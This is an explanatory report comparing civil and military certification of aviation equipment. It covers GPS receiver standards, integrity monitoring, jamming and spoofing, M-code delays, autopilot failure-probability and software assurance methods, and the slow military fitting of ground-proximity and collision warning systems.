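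Little of the evidence on PRK and LASIK applies to implantable lenses. The surgeon barely changes the shape of the cornea, so tests of the LASIK flap are irrelevant, and altitude should matter less. Flight doctors would want to know whether the lens can shift under high acceleration or a blow to the head, whether its edge causes glare at night when the pupil is wide, and whether it raises the pressure inside the eye over a long career. Centrifuge tests could show within weeks whether acceleration moves the lens, but measuring the long-term effect on eye pressure takes years of follow-up, which civilian patients have been providing since 2004.

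## GPS receivers: a military system certified first for civilians

The U.S. military built the Global Positioning System (GPS), but the FAA, a civil regulator, set the standard for flying by it in cloud. In December 1992 it published TSO-C129, its first minimum standard for GPS receivers. Civil pilots were soon using compliant receivers for instrument flight, in which the pilot cannot see outside and relies on the cockpit displays. Military aircraft share airspace with airliners, so the Pentagon then had to show that its own receivers were as good as the civil ones.

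The armed forces did not accept civil receivers for combat, because an enemy can jam or fake the signal the receivers depend on.

### The civil signal and the encrypted signal

Each GPS satellite broadcasts a code timed by an atomic clock. A receiver measures how long the code took to arrive, multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance, and combines the distances from several satellites to find its position.

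The civil code runs at about one million steps per second. Its specification is public, so any company can build a receiver, and anyone with the right equipment can build a transmitter that imitates a satellite. The older military code runs ten times as fast, and satellites broadcast it on two frequencies. The upper atmosphere delays the two frequencies by different amounts, so a receiver that uses both can calculate and remove the delay. The Pentagon normally encrypts this code, so only receivers loaded with secret keys can use it.

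In the 1990s the Pentagon deliberately made the civil GPS signal less accurate under a policy called selective availability. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Global Positioning System (GPS) Navigation Equipment* (1994), an advisory circular for companies installing receivers, named this as the largest source of error in the system. The satellites' clocks and orbit data contributed only a few feet of error. The Pentagon guaranteed only that civil positions would be within 100 meters horizontally 95% of the time, and within 300 meters 99.99% of the time.

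President Clinton ended selective availability in 2000. Since then, accuracy has been a much weaker reason to prefer a military receiver, and resistance to interference has been a stronger one. Dyer (2026) told a House subcommittee that more than six billion GPS devices are now in operation.

### How a receiver notices a bad satellite

A satellite can broadcast the wrong time or position, and the FAA warned that the military's ground controllers might take up to two hours to detect and correct the error. A pilot descending through cloud cannot wait that long, so the FAA required the receiver to check the satellites itself, a function called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM).

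A receiver has to work out four unknowns: its latitude, longitude and altitude, and the error in its cheap clock. Readings from four satellites are just enough for this, but the receiver can't detect whether one of them is wrong. With a fifth, it can check the readings against one another.

This is easier to see on a straight road, where the only unknowns are position and clock error. With transmitter A to the west of the receiver and B to the east, two readings are just enough to solve for both. A third transmitter, C, ten kilometers west of A, makes a check possible. Whatever the receiver's position or clock error, C's reading should be exactly ten kilometers longer than A's. If a fault makes A's reading 300 meters too long, the gap shrinks to 9.7 kilometers and the receiver can raise an alarm. Without C, the same fault would move the calculated position by 150 meters, undetected. The receiver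 still can't identify whether A or C is at fault, and it can't detect a fault in B because it has no second reading from the east. This is why the FAA asked for five satellites "with good geometry" and not simply five.

With n satellites there are n − 4 spare readings. The receiver finds the position and clock error that best fit all n readings, then adds up the squares of the misfits. If every satellite is healthy and the measurement noise has standard deviation σ, that sum divided by σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 4 degrees of freedom. The designer can therefore choose a threshold that the sum will almost never exceed when all the satellites are healthy. With six or more satellites, the receiver can also leave out each one in turn to find the one whose reading does not fit the others.

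The FAA expected this check to be available more than 99% of the time for approaches in the United States, given 24 working satellites and data from the aircraft's altimeter. Elsewhere there would be gaps.

### What the FAA approved

TSO-C129 divided receivers into classes. Class A covered self-contained units, Class B covered sensors that feed a larger navigation system, and Class C covered sensors that guide an airliner's autopilot. Some receivers in each class could be used for runway approaches, and others only for the earlier parts of a flight.

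The FAA required the receiver's position error to stay within 0.124 nautical miles (about 230 meters) en route and 0.056 nautical miles (about 104 meters) on approach, 95% of the time. The approach limit was only slightly looser than the 100 meters that the Pentagon was guaranteeing. The FAA set both limits on the assumption that selective availability, the error that the military deliberately added to the civilian signal, was on.

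The approval also let pilots use GPS for instrument flight only as a supplement, so the aircraft still needed a working receiver for another system, such as the ground radio beacons that pilots had used for decades. It allowed only non-precision approaches, which guide the aircraft sideways but not vertically. Owners could still install a receiver that did not meet TSO-C129 for use in clear weather, but they had to put a placard stating this limit in front of the pilot.

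The FAA also considered interference, but mostly the accidental kind. Installers had to show that the receiver did not disturb other equipment on the aircraft, and that it warned the pilot when it could no longer navigate. Under the circular's two-sentence paragraph on "anti-spoofing", receivers only had to recognize a warning flag in the satellites' broadcast.

### The Pentagon's copy

The FAA has no authority over how the military equips its aircraft, but a military transport crossing civil airspace must be able to stay on its assigned track like any other aircraft. The Pentagon therefore wrote its own version of the civil standard, called a Military Standard Order (MSO). It is the GPS Joint Program Office's *Airborne Supplemental Navigation Equipment Using the Global Positioning System* (2005), better known as MSO-C129b.

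The Pentagon's order for GPS receivers, MSO-C129b, reuses the number of the FAA's TSO-C129 and states that its similarity to the civil standard "is intentional". The FAA had taken its performance requirements from a July 1991 document by RTCA, an American body that writes standards for aircraft electronics. The military order cites the same document and lists exceptions. Some airspace requires aircraft to stay within a set distance of their track, from 20 nautical miles over oceans to 0.3 on some approaches. Wherever that applies, a receiver that meets the military order is an acceptable substitute for one that meets TSO-C129a, the FAA's revised version.

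Most of the exceptions concern the encrypted signal. A military receiver has to work in three modes:

| Mode | When the receiver uses it | Source of the position |
|---|---|---|
| Keyed | Normally, once the crew has loaded valid keys | The encrypted signal only, apart from first locking on |
| Lock-out | When the operator commands it | The civil signal only, with the keys kept in memory |
| Unkeyed | When there are no valid keys or someone has erased them | Unencrypted signals |

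Switching into or out of lock-out mode must take no more than eight seconds, and the aircraft must not lose navigation during the switch. The Pentagon also wanted receivers to pass the accuracy tests in keyed mode with signals about half as strong as those in the civil tests.

Lock-out mode makes an expensive military receiver behave like a civil one. The GPS Wing's *Airborne Navigation Sensors Using the Global Positioning System* (2010), a later order for a newer kind of receiver, explains that some countries may allow navigation by the civil signal in their airspace but not by the encrypted one. The GPS Wing, which by then ran the program, called these rules "national peculiarities", but they have a reasonable basis, since a foreign regulator can test the civil signal and the receivers that use it but has to accept the encrypted signal without testing it. Under MSO-C129b, a receiver that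 cannot switch to the civil signal may still qualify with a waiver, but the aircraft carrying it may be kept out of certain airspace.

The 2010 military order requires receivers to use the altimeter as an extra input for detecting bad satellites, which the civil standard only recommended. But unlike the civil standard, the order doesn't require receivers to use the FAA's Wide Area Augmentation System, which broadcasts corrections to GPS from extra satellites. As a result, these military receivers can't replace civil ones for precision approaches, in which the receiver also guides the aircraft's descent.

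The 2005 text, MSO-C129b, was the second revision of MSO-C129, so the Pentagon took at most thirteen years after TSO-C129 to produce a matching order. It adopted the civil requirements nearly unchanged, with new engineering in the keys and the modes, so it can have spent little of that time checking whether those requirements were sound.

### Older military aircraft in Britain and Canada

Many military aircraft are older than these standards, and their navigation equipment meets neither the civil version nor the military one. The British Military Aviation Authority's *Certification of military Airborne Communications, Navigation and Surveillance designs* (2025) is a notice for the engineers responsible for such aircraft, who must show that the equipment performs at least as well as civil equipment in accuracy, integrity, continuity and ability to work with other systems.

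Military commanders can usually accept extra risk for a mission, but they cannot accept the risk of using equipment that falls short of a minimum. This is probably because poor navigation in shared airspace also endangers airline passengers, and a military commander has no right to accept that risk for them.

The British authority accepts the American MSOs as evidence. After assessing the U.S. Air Force office that certifies military receivers, it also began accepting that office's approvals. It warns that an MSO is not equivalent to the civil standard in every respect. For example, an MSO for a GPS sensor doesn't cover the flight computer that uses the sensor's output.

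The Government of Canada's *Additional Considerations for PBN Design Changes to Legacy Military Aircraft* lists the shortfalls engineers tend to find when they compare an older aircraft with the civil rules for performance-based navigation (PBN), which means flying to a required accuracy. The aircraft may have one satellite receiver where the rules call for two. Its software may not have been developed to civil standards, or its displays may be too coarse. Some aircraft have no proper flight management computer, only similar functions inside the mission computer. Navigation data may come from a U.S. military database without the checks that the civil rules require at each stage.

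Canada's engineers can evaluate equipment that lacks a civil or military approval against the underlying industry standards, which takes a lot of work. If that fails, they can replace the equipment, approve the aircraft for less demanding routes, or have the crew follow procedures that make up for what is missing. Of these three options, only replacement is expensive, which helps explain why an air force may fly an old aircraft for decades with limits on where it can go.

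### Why a certified civil receiver is not accepted for combat

Jamming works because GPS signals are extremely weak. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometers up, and their civil signal reaches the ground at roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts. By the standard formula for radio waves in open air, a one-watt jammer's signal would be about 23,000 times stronger than this at ten kilometers and about 230 times stronger at 100 kilometers, assuming simple antennas and a clear line of sight.

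A receiver can pick out a signal buried in noise because it knows the signal's code. A typical civil receiver that has already locked on can tolerate interference roughly a thousand times stronger than the signal, so the one-watt jammer would block it out to about 50 kilometers. The encrypted code runs ten times as fast, which spreads the signal over ten times as much of the radio spectrum and lets a receiver tolerate about ten times as much jamming for a signal of the same strength. Because jamming power falls with the square of the distance, this cuts the blocked radius by a factor of √10, to about 15 kilometers, though a stronger jammer would cancel that gain.

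Spoofing means broadcasting a false signal so that the receiver calculates the wrong position or time. Encryption protects much better against spoofing than against jamming, because an enemy without the keys can't generate the military code, though they could still record the real signal and rebroadcast it with a delay. A civil receiver has no such protection, and integrity monitoring is of limited help. It detects a satellite that disagrees with the others, but a competent spoofer broadcasts a full set of signals consistent with a single false position, so the receiver accepts them. The receiver has a good chance of raising an alarm only if it is tracking a mixture of real and false signals.

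Even the military orders depend on assumptions about the radio environment. For lock-out and unkeyed modes, the GPS Wing assumed in 2010 that the real environment would be consistent with the one in the order's appendix, which came from the civil standard. An opponent has no reason to limit interference to those conditions. For keyed mode, the GPS Wing assumed that the interference would match each receiver's own military specification.

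The Pentagon has long required forces in combat to use receivers for the encrypted signal unless they have a waiver. The largest early exception came in 1990 and 1991. When the United States sent troops to the Gulf after Iraq invaded Kuwait, it had too few military receivers for an army that had to cross open desert. It bought thousands of commercial receivers, and the Pentagon turned off selective availability to make them more accurate. They worked well, and soldiers wanted more.

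Iraq did not seriously try to jam GPS in that war, so the experience was good evidence that civil receivers could survive desert conditions and use by soldiers, but it did not show how they would perform against deliberate interference. It did show that the policy could give way within months when soldiers would otherwise have had no receiver. The decision was reasonable because, in a desert without landmarks, a receiver that an enemy might jam is more useful than a paper map, as long as the troops keep the map.

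The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, noted the heavy use of jammers in Syria and Ukraine and judged that the United States would probably face the same in any major conflict. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Spent Decades and Billions Hardening GPS* (2026), an account of a GAO review from October 2026, reports that Russian jamming reduced the effectiveness of one type of GPS-guided munition by as much as 80%. Another type was still disrupted up to 40% of the time after countermeasures. The United States had supplied some of the affected weapons. American guided munitions carry military receivers, and a civil receiver would have done worse.

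### M-code

The Pentagon's remedy is M-code, a newer military signal. GAO's *GPS Modernization* (2024) describes it as stronger than the older encrypted signal, spread over a wider band of frequencies to make jamming harder, and better encrypted to prevent spoofing. Work on it began in 1999. According to Breaking Defense's *Light at the end of M-code’s tunnel* (2026), the Pentagon had hoped the services would start using it in 2009.

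M-code needs new satellites, new ground control software and new receivers. The satellites came first, beginning with one that reached orbit in 2005. By May 2024, 24 of the 31 satellites in operation could broadcast the signal. GAO reported in June 2023 that three more could help, but that the Pentagon might not be able to keep all 27 available over the next decade.

The ground system, the Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX), was a failure. The Pentagon started developing it in 2010. GAO's *GPS Modernization* review of May 2022 gave 2023 as the expected date, and two years later auditors expected it by December 2025. The Space Force accepted it from the contractor, Raytheon, in July 2025, with waivers for several shortcomings, including one in how the system keeps time accurate across the satellites.

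Bureaucracy Times reports that further tests then found problems in many areas, which Space Force officials thought might endanger existing military and civilian GPS service. The Pentagon canceled OCX in April 2026, after spending about $6.27 billion, and decided to upgrade the old control system instead. *OCX Replacement, Reviving R-GPS* (2026), from the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, also describes the collapse of OCX. The next contract to maintain and upgrade the old system is planned for mid-2028, according to DefenseScoop's *Space Systems Command eyes mid-2028 for GPS sustainment upgrade contract* (2026).

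OCX is a good argument for testing before acceptance. Tests of the whole system found faults that the contractor had missed and the Space Force had not caught when it accepted the system in 2025, and canceling did less harm than damaging a service that billions of people use. The case also reflects badly on a process that took fifteen years to reach those tests.

Receivers are the largest part of the work. About 700 types of weapon system need M-code, and the Pentagon may eventually buy more than a million receivers. By July 2026 the Army had fielded nearly 4,000 and expected to field another 2,000 by the end of September, for a total of about 6,000, or 0.6% of a million. SatNews' *GAO Report Finds Full Deployment of Secure Military GPS Receivers Delayed* (2026) puts full deployment in 2049 or later, half a century after development began.

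| Milestone | Earlier target | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First use across the services | 2009 | Army ground units have some receivers; aircraft and ships are still in testing |
| New ground control system | 2023, then December 2025 | Canceled in April |
| Operational test on a Navy destroyer | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal year 2027 |
| First delivery of smaller chips and cards | 2026 | Still in development |

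In 2011, Congress tried to speed up the change by barring the Pentagon from buying GPS equipment after fiscal year 2017 unless it can receive M-code, but it allowed the Secretary of Defense to waive the rule. GAO found that because the M-code cards were late, the Pentagon issued waivers for the hundreds of types of weapon system that will eventually use them. The waivers mostly let the services keep buying older military receivers, which is a smaller concession than letting them buy civil ones. But they covered nearly everything the ban was meant to cover, so the ban had little effect on what the services bought.

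Testing explains only some of the delay. The Marine Corps finished its field evaluation of the ground receiver card in September 2021, and nearly five years later the Army had equipped only a small part of its forces. The destroyer test has slipped partly because operations have made it hard to get one of the Navy's 75 destroyers of the right class. Col. Jameson Locklear, who runs the Air Force office now in charge of the receivers, told reporters in July 2026 that the Navy was committed to finding one.

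The tests that did take place found two problems. When the Army tried the aviation card in its Gray Eagle drone, the card was less accurate than the program required. The Army decided that the card was accurate enough for its purposes and persuaded the Pentagon's requirements council to relax the requirement. "It turned out we didn't actually need something better," Locklear said. Testers also found a separate software fault that affected precision, and the developers fixed it. Finding the fault was worthwhile, but the program lost time trying to meet an accuracy requirement that was too strict.

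Slow adoption also creates supply problems. The first generation of M-code cards depends on a specially designed chip made only by GlobalFoundries, which is phasing out production because the commercial market has moved to newer technology. Defense officials arranged to buy nearly a million chips in advance, enough to last until about 2030. If full deployment takes until 2049, receivers built after that stock runs out will need a newer chip, which is still in development.

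Money and organization explain much of the rest of the delay. Brian Manning, chief executive of Xona, which is developing a commercial alternative to GPS, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that building satellites costs relatively little compared with deploying all the user equipment (*What the Space Force Is Eyeing for Its Future GPS Enterprise*). He has an interest in saying so, but the M-code record supports him. In October 2026 GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Air Force each look for navigation projects they could merge, and the Pentagon agreed, according to RNTF's *GAO Dings DOD on PNT Leadership... Again* (2026).

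### Spoofed airliners

Civil regulators could treat jamming and spoofing as a military concern until recently, when armed forces began interfering with GPS near the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, where airliners also fly. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight dispatchers, estimated in September 2024 that spoofing had risen from about 300 flights a day that January to about 1,500 by August. The affected aircraft had certified receivers, but spoofing could still shift an aircraft's clock and calculated position, and set off false warnings that it was about to hit the ground.

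Aircraft makers have had to respond to interference after certification. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-phase plan for dealing with radio-frequency interference (RFI) that affects satellite navigation (GNSS) on Boeing's aircraft. The plan draws on a tool that logs the symptoms on each aircraft and where it was at the time. Boeing is now collecting evidence on a hazard that the original certification could leave out. A House subcommittee discussed enforcement against interference at its hearing in June 2026, according to Inside GNSS's *Congress Weighs the State of U.S. PNT* (2026).

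The harm from GPS jamming so far is easily overstated. One headline on RNTF's website blames jamming for 38 deaths, with a picture of the Azerbaijan Airlines jet that crashed in December 2024. Jamming had disrupted the crew's attempts to land at Grozny, in southern Russia, but a Russian air-defense missile exploding nearby crippled the aircraft. Airliners also have other means of navigating, partly because the FAA insisted in 1994 that GPS should only be a supplement.

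GPS had an excellent civil safety record for some thirty years, but that record was almost no evidence of resistance to spoofing, because hardly anyone was spoofing. The armed forces were right to distrust it on this point, but their own receivers can still be vulnerable. In a country that allows navigation only by the civil signal, a military crew has to lock out the encrypted one, which makes its receiver as easy to spoof as an airliner's. The crew can switch back within eight seconds, but only if they notice that something is wrong.

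## Autopilots and collision-warning equipment

An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls, so a fault in one can cause a crash more directly than a fault in a navigation receiver. Civil regulators therefore want strong evidence of how often an autopilot will fail and what happens when it does. Armed forces were using autopilots decades before regulators had a method for producing that evidence. There is no sign that any military delayed adopting plain autopilots after civil approval.

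Audits and accident reports do document a lag in adopting equipment that warns a crew of an impending collision. American airliners had to carry it up to two decades before American military transports did, and lack of money explains most of the difference.

### How the FAA judges an autopilot

Manufacturers of large airplanes can follow the method in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Engineers list the ways a system can fail and classify each failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people on board. They then have to show that failures with worse effects are rarer. The autopilot examples in this table are only illustrations, since a failure's class depends on the aircraft.

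| Severity | Example | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The autopilot disconnects in cruise, with a clear warning | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | It disconnects in cloud near a busy airport, and the crew's workload jumps | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | It pitches the aircraft violently enough to injure a few passengers seriously | About 1 in 10 million | B |
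| Catastrophic | It pushes the nose down just above the runway | About 1 in a billion | A |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from accident history. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the next step is to assume a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing by 100, which is a round number rather than an actual count, leaves one per billion hours for each condition.

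No manufacturer can demonstrate a rate as low as one failure per billion flight hours by flying. By the rule of three, it would need three billion hours without a failure, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take 1,000 years to accumulate them. Engineers have to calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts instead.

The calculated risk of a double failure depends on the assumption that the failures are independent. Suppose that an autopilot has two computers, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, and that the aircraft is in danger only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a tenth of the limit of 10⁻⁹. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both computers, such as a shared power supply, that adds 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit.

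For this reason the FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. It began assigning numerical probabilities to failures in 1982 and still treats them as a supplement to engineering judgment.

Software needs separate treatment because it does not wear out. A programming error is present from the start and appears whenever certain inputs trigger it, so engineers cannot look up its failure rate. Instead, they control how the software is developed, usually by following DO-178C, a standard that RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels of rigor, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, and level D has 26.

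The levels differ partly in how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. Imagine a rule that the autopilot may engage if the altitude data are valid and either the left or the right computer is healthy. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make each decision come out both ways, which takes two tests here. At level A, they must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes four:

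| Altitude data valid | Left computer healthy | Right computer healthy | Autopilot engages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in the altitude data, the first and third only in the left computer, and the last two only in the right computer. This kind of testing relies on a programmer having written the decisions down, which is one reason it suits learned software badly.

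The method also depends on classifying each failure correctly. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could push the nose down without a pilot command, using data from one sensor at a time. Boeing judged that a false activation in normal flight would be no worse than "major" because it expected pilots to respond within seconds. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congress then told the FAA to get clearer documentation of failure modes and pilot response times from manufacturers, and the 2024 guidance carries out that instruction.

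### How the armed forces accept a risk

Military engineers also class hazards by severity and probability, but they end up with a level of risk instead of a pass or fail. The usual American reference is *MIL-STD-882E*, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, which has this default matrix:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
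| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The U.S. military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, classifies a hazard as catastrophic if it could cause a single death or a loss of $10 million or more. The FAA uses the term only for failures that would kill at least two people, normally with the loss of the airplane.

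A named official may then accept the risk in writing. Usually a program manager can accept a medium or low risk, the executive above that manager a serious one, and only the service's top acquisition official a high one. AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, a guide to defense purchasing, quotes the standard's requirement that a user representative formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. If accident reports later change the estimate, an official has to accept the revised risk.

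The services tailor their airworthiness criteria for aircraft from a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516. When an aircraft falls short of a criterion, engineers assess the shortfall with a risk matrix. The USAF Airworthiness Office requires this assessment before the Air Force's airworthiness authority can issue a military type certificate or a flight release.

A failure that would destroy an aircraft and has a probability of one in 100 million per flight hour is ten times as likely as the civil limit allows, so the FAA would reject the design. The military standard's example figures measure probability over the life of one aircraft. Over 8,000 hours, the probability of this failure is 0.00008, which counts as remote, so the risk is rated serious and an executive may accept it if the users agree. A failure exactly at the civil limit would also be rated a serious risk (0.000008 over the aircraft's life),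 so the military matrix is not simply more lenient. Unlike the FAA, the military official may weigh the mission against the risk.

In principle, an armed force should be able to accept a new autopilot sooner than an airline can, and this is what happened. In the Second World War, American bombers flew their bombing runs on an autopilot linked to the bombsight. In September 1947, an Air Force C-54 transport crossed the Atlantic from Newfoundland to England with its autopilot handling the takeoff, cruise and landing. A Navy jet landed automatically on an aircraft carrier in August 1957. The first airliner to land automatically with fare-paying passengers was a British Trident in 1965, after years of work by a government unit that had grown out of wartime military research.

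### Ground-proximity warning

Crews sometimes fly a working aircraft into a mountain or the sea because they do not know where they are. The first device to address this, the ground-proximity warning system (GPWS), uses a radio altimeter to measure the height above the ground directly below and sounds an alarm if the ground is getting closer too quickly. It measures nothing ahead of the aircraft, so it may give very little warning of a cliff.

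The FAA required ground proximity warning systems on large airliners in 1974, extended the rule to smaller aircraft in 1978 and covered all turbine-powered airplanes with ten or more passenger seats in 1992, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2002). The military services had no plan to put the system in all their passenger and troop transports until 1996, 22 years after the first civil rule.

The plan was a response to a crash on April 3, 1996, when an Air Force CT-43, the military version of the Boeing 737-200, flew into a hillside while approaching Dubrovnik, Croatia. All 35 people on board died, including US Commerce Secretary Ron Brown. Kozaryn (1996) reported in *Air Force Takes Corrective Action*, an article for the Pentagon's news service, that Air Force investigators blamed command failures, crew errors and a badly designed approach procedure.

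The CT-43 also had only one radio direction finder, but the crew needed two to follow the beacon-based approach properly, one to hold the course and one to identify the point at which to abandon the landing and climb. *The T-43A Accident near Dubrovnik*, a note by the German system-safety research group RVS, concluded that the accident showed the risk of not using up-to-date avionics. The Wikipedia article *1996 Croatia USAF CT-43 crash* adds that, unlike civil 737s, the aircraft had no flight data recorder or cockpit voice recorder.

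It is less clear that a military lag in warning equipment caused the crash. According to GAO, the CT-43 had the basic GPWS. That system silences some of its warnings when the wheels and flaps are down for landing, which probably explains why it did not prevent the crash. A senior military safety official reported that the enhanced version would almost certainly have done so. Enhanced GPWS compares the aircraft's GPS position with a stored terrain map. It alerts the crew about 60 seconds before a collision and gives a pull-up warning at about 30 seconds.

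But the FAA was only starting to approve enhanced GPWS in 1996 and did not require it until March 2000, so an airline's 737 would probably not have had it at Dubrovnik either. An airline would, however, have either installed the second direction finder or kept its crew off that approach.

The FAA had good evidence for the enhanced system. In 1996 it studied 44 accidents involving smaller aircraft between 1985 and 1994 and concluded that the basic system would have prevented 75% of them and the enhanced one 95%. Another study examined nine accidents involving larger aircraft and found that the basic system should have prevented four and the enhanced one would have prevented all nine. These are analysts' judgments about how crews would have responded to a warning, so the real benefit may be smaller.

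### Collision avoidance

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) helps prevent collisions with other aircraft. It sends radio queries to their transponders, devices that reply with an aircraft's identity and altitude. It calculates the distance from how long the reply takes, and the time to the closest approach from how fast the distance is shrinking. TCAS I only alerts the pilots. TCAS II also tells them to climb or descend, and if both aircraft have it, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

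GAO reported in 1988 that the U.S. Navy was sponsoring industry's development of TCAS I, a collision-warning system, while the FAA was still drafting its rule to require such equipment. Congress had ordered the rule after a midair collision over California in 1986. The FAA issued it in January 1989, and by 1993 every airliner with more than 30 passenger seats had TCAS II. The FAA told GAO's auditors that midair collisions between civil aircraft in the United States then fell by 80%.

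On April 8, 1987, an Air Force C-141 transport on a training flight climbed steeply out of McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey and passed within 300 feet of a commuter airliner. The airliner's captain dived to the right, and a passenger and the flight attendant suffered minor injuries. The C-141's crew learned of the near miss only after landing. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1991), a letter to the Secretary of the Air Force, noted that Air Force aircraft had no TCAS collision-warning equipment.

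The letter was mainly about the controllers at the base, whose radar computer could not alert them to converging aircraft. The Air Force had bought 54 upgraded units, all delivered by November 1990, and controllers who tried them liked them. But the Air Force had not arranged a maintenance contract, so it postponed installation for about a year and spent the installation money on other things.

Ten years after the near miss, on September 13, 1997, a C-141 from the same base collided with a German air force Tupolev Tu-154 at 35,000 feet off Namibia, killing all 33 people on the two aircraft. The American crew had done nothing wrong. The German crew was at the wrong altitude for its direction of flight, and controllers in the region had not passed on its flight plan or position, according to *Remembering the Crew of the 1997 Midair Collision* (Ell, 2021). Ell, a photojournalist, had worked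 at McGuire and knew some of the C-141's crew.

Neither aircraft had TCAS. The American investigators concluded that a working set on either one could have prevented the accident, and the closing speed supports this conclusion. If both aircraft were flying at about 450 knots and met nearly head-on, the gap was closing by a quarter of a nautical mile every second. FAA guidance allows about 12 seconds for a pilot to see another aircraft, recognize the danger and avoid it, so a pilot would have had to spot the other jet from about three miles. The Tupolev's voice recorder shows that somebody on board saw the C-141 moments before the impact. At that altitude, TCAS II tells the crew to climb or descend about 35 seconds before the closest approach, when the two aircraft would still have been almost nine miles apart.

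TCAS had been on the C-141's budget plan for five years. In Code7700's *Case Study C-141 65-9405 & Luftwaffe 74*, a pilot who had worked as a Pentagon budget officer recalls that his office funded TCAS for several types of aircraft about three years before the collision, but then lost the money. His boss, a three-star general and career fighter pilot, told him that the pilot was there to use his eyes. This is one man's recollection, but it fits the other evidence.

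### Fitting the fleet

After the Dubrovnik crash, Defense Secretary William Perry ordered a review of safety equipment, and the Air Force moved $264 million to install and upgrade it. In August 1996, the Air Force planned to have GPWS and TCAS on the aircraft that carried senior leaders by 2001 and on all other passenger and troop transports by 2005.

The Defense Science Board (1997) found six months later that the second phase of the plan had no money. Its task force on aviation safety also noted that civil airliners chartered by the Pentagon had to have the full set of safety equipment, while troops on the military's own transports often flew with less. The board blamed budget procedures, which rewarded combat equipment and a low purchase price but gave no credit for preventing accidents.

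The board projected that spending $1.75 billion on safety over ten years would avoid about $3.27 billion in accident losses and pay for itself by the sixth year. It assumed that accidents would fall 10% a year from the fourth year onward, so the projection shows what the board considered plausible but is not evidence that the spending would work.

Public pressure also grew in 1997, first when a U.S. House subcommittee took up a series of close calls between military and civil aircraft in New Mexico, Texas, Maryland and off the New Jersey coast, and then after the collision off Namibia. In March 1998, one day before the accident report came out, Defense Secretary William Cohen announced that the Pentagon would speed up installation of TCAS and enhanced GPWS on transports and trainers. Aviation Week & Space Technology remarked that this put him ahead of the public relations curve.

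Cohen's order on enhanced GPWS came two years before the FAA's rule, but installation took much longer. GAO's audit shows how far the services had got by 2001:

| Service | Aircraft counted | Share with the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, January 2001 | Passenger and troop transports | 49% had GPWS and TCAS |
| Navy, July 2001 | Passenger aircraft | Under 20% had GPWS and TCAS |
| Army, August 2001 | 294 fixed-wing aircraft | 13% had enhanced GPWS, 31% had TCAS |
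| Coast Guard, 1998 | All airplanes and helicopters | 100% had TCAS |

Some military schedules for installing the equipment ran to 2009, twenty years after the FAA's TCAS rule. The Coast Guard finished a decade earlier. Its fleet was much smaller, but it was also part of the Department of Transportation at the time, as was the FAA, and its aircraft routinely flew search and rescue missions among civil traffic.

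No service had prohibited this equipment, and the auditors found no long trial that explained the delay. They attributed the delay to safety and combat readiness competing for money. The Pentagon had also replaced five safety posts in the Secretary's office with a single employee, who was responsible for aviation, fire services, traffic and workplace safety.

The services had good reasons to leave warning equipment off some aircraft. The Army's helicopters fly so low that a ground alarm would sound constantly, and the Army preferred to spend the money on better night vision. Fighters in formation fly close enough together to set off a collision alarm, as loose formations did when the Air Force tested its new alert for radar controllers. An aircraft that answers radio queries reveals its position to an enemy. These reasons don't apply to a transport carrying passengers through civil airspace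 in peacetime.

When a hazard came from military operations, a service could act faster than the FAA. GAO's auditors also looked at a type of wire insulation that cracked in damp conditions and could then char and short-circuit. The Navy, whose aircraft are exposed to salt air, stopped preferring it in December 1985 and removed it from the wettest parts of its aircraft. The FAA issued advice but never ordered airlines to remove it. Airliners have drier wiring with gentler bends, so both decisions may have been right.

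### An automatic pull-up for fighters

A collision warning can't help a pilot who has passed out. Hard turns in a fighter drain blood from the pilot's brain, and a pilot who loses consciousness may not recover in time to avoid a crash. Other pilots become disoriented in cloud or concentrate on a target for too long. Air Force researchers have estimated that flying into the ground accounted for about a quarter of F-16 losses and three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

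The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it takes over the controls, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and hands back control. The pilot can override it at any time. Civil aviation had no such system to copy or certify against, so there was no lag behind civilian approval, and the relevant delay is between working prototypes and use.

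Engineers tested early versions of an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on a research F-16 in the 1980s. The Defense Science Board urged the Pentagon in 1997 to accelerate the work, and the Air Force recommended that fighters have a system that could take control of the aircraft. An American and Swedish team flew an improved version in 1998, but operational F-16s did not receive the system until 2014.

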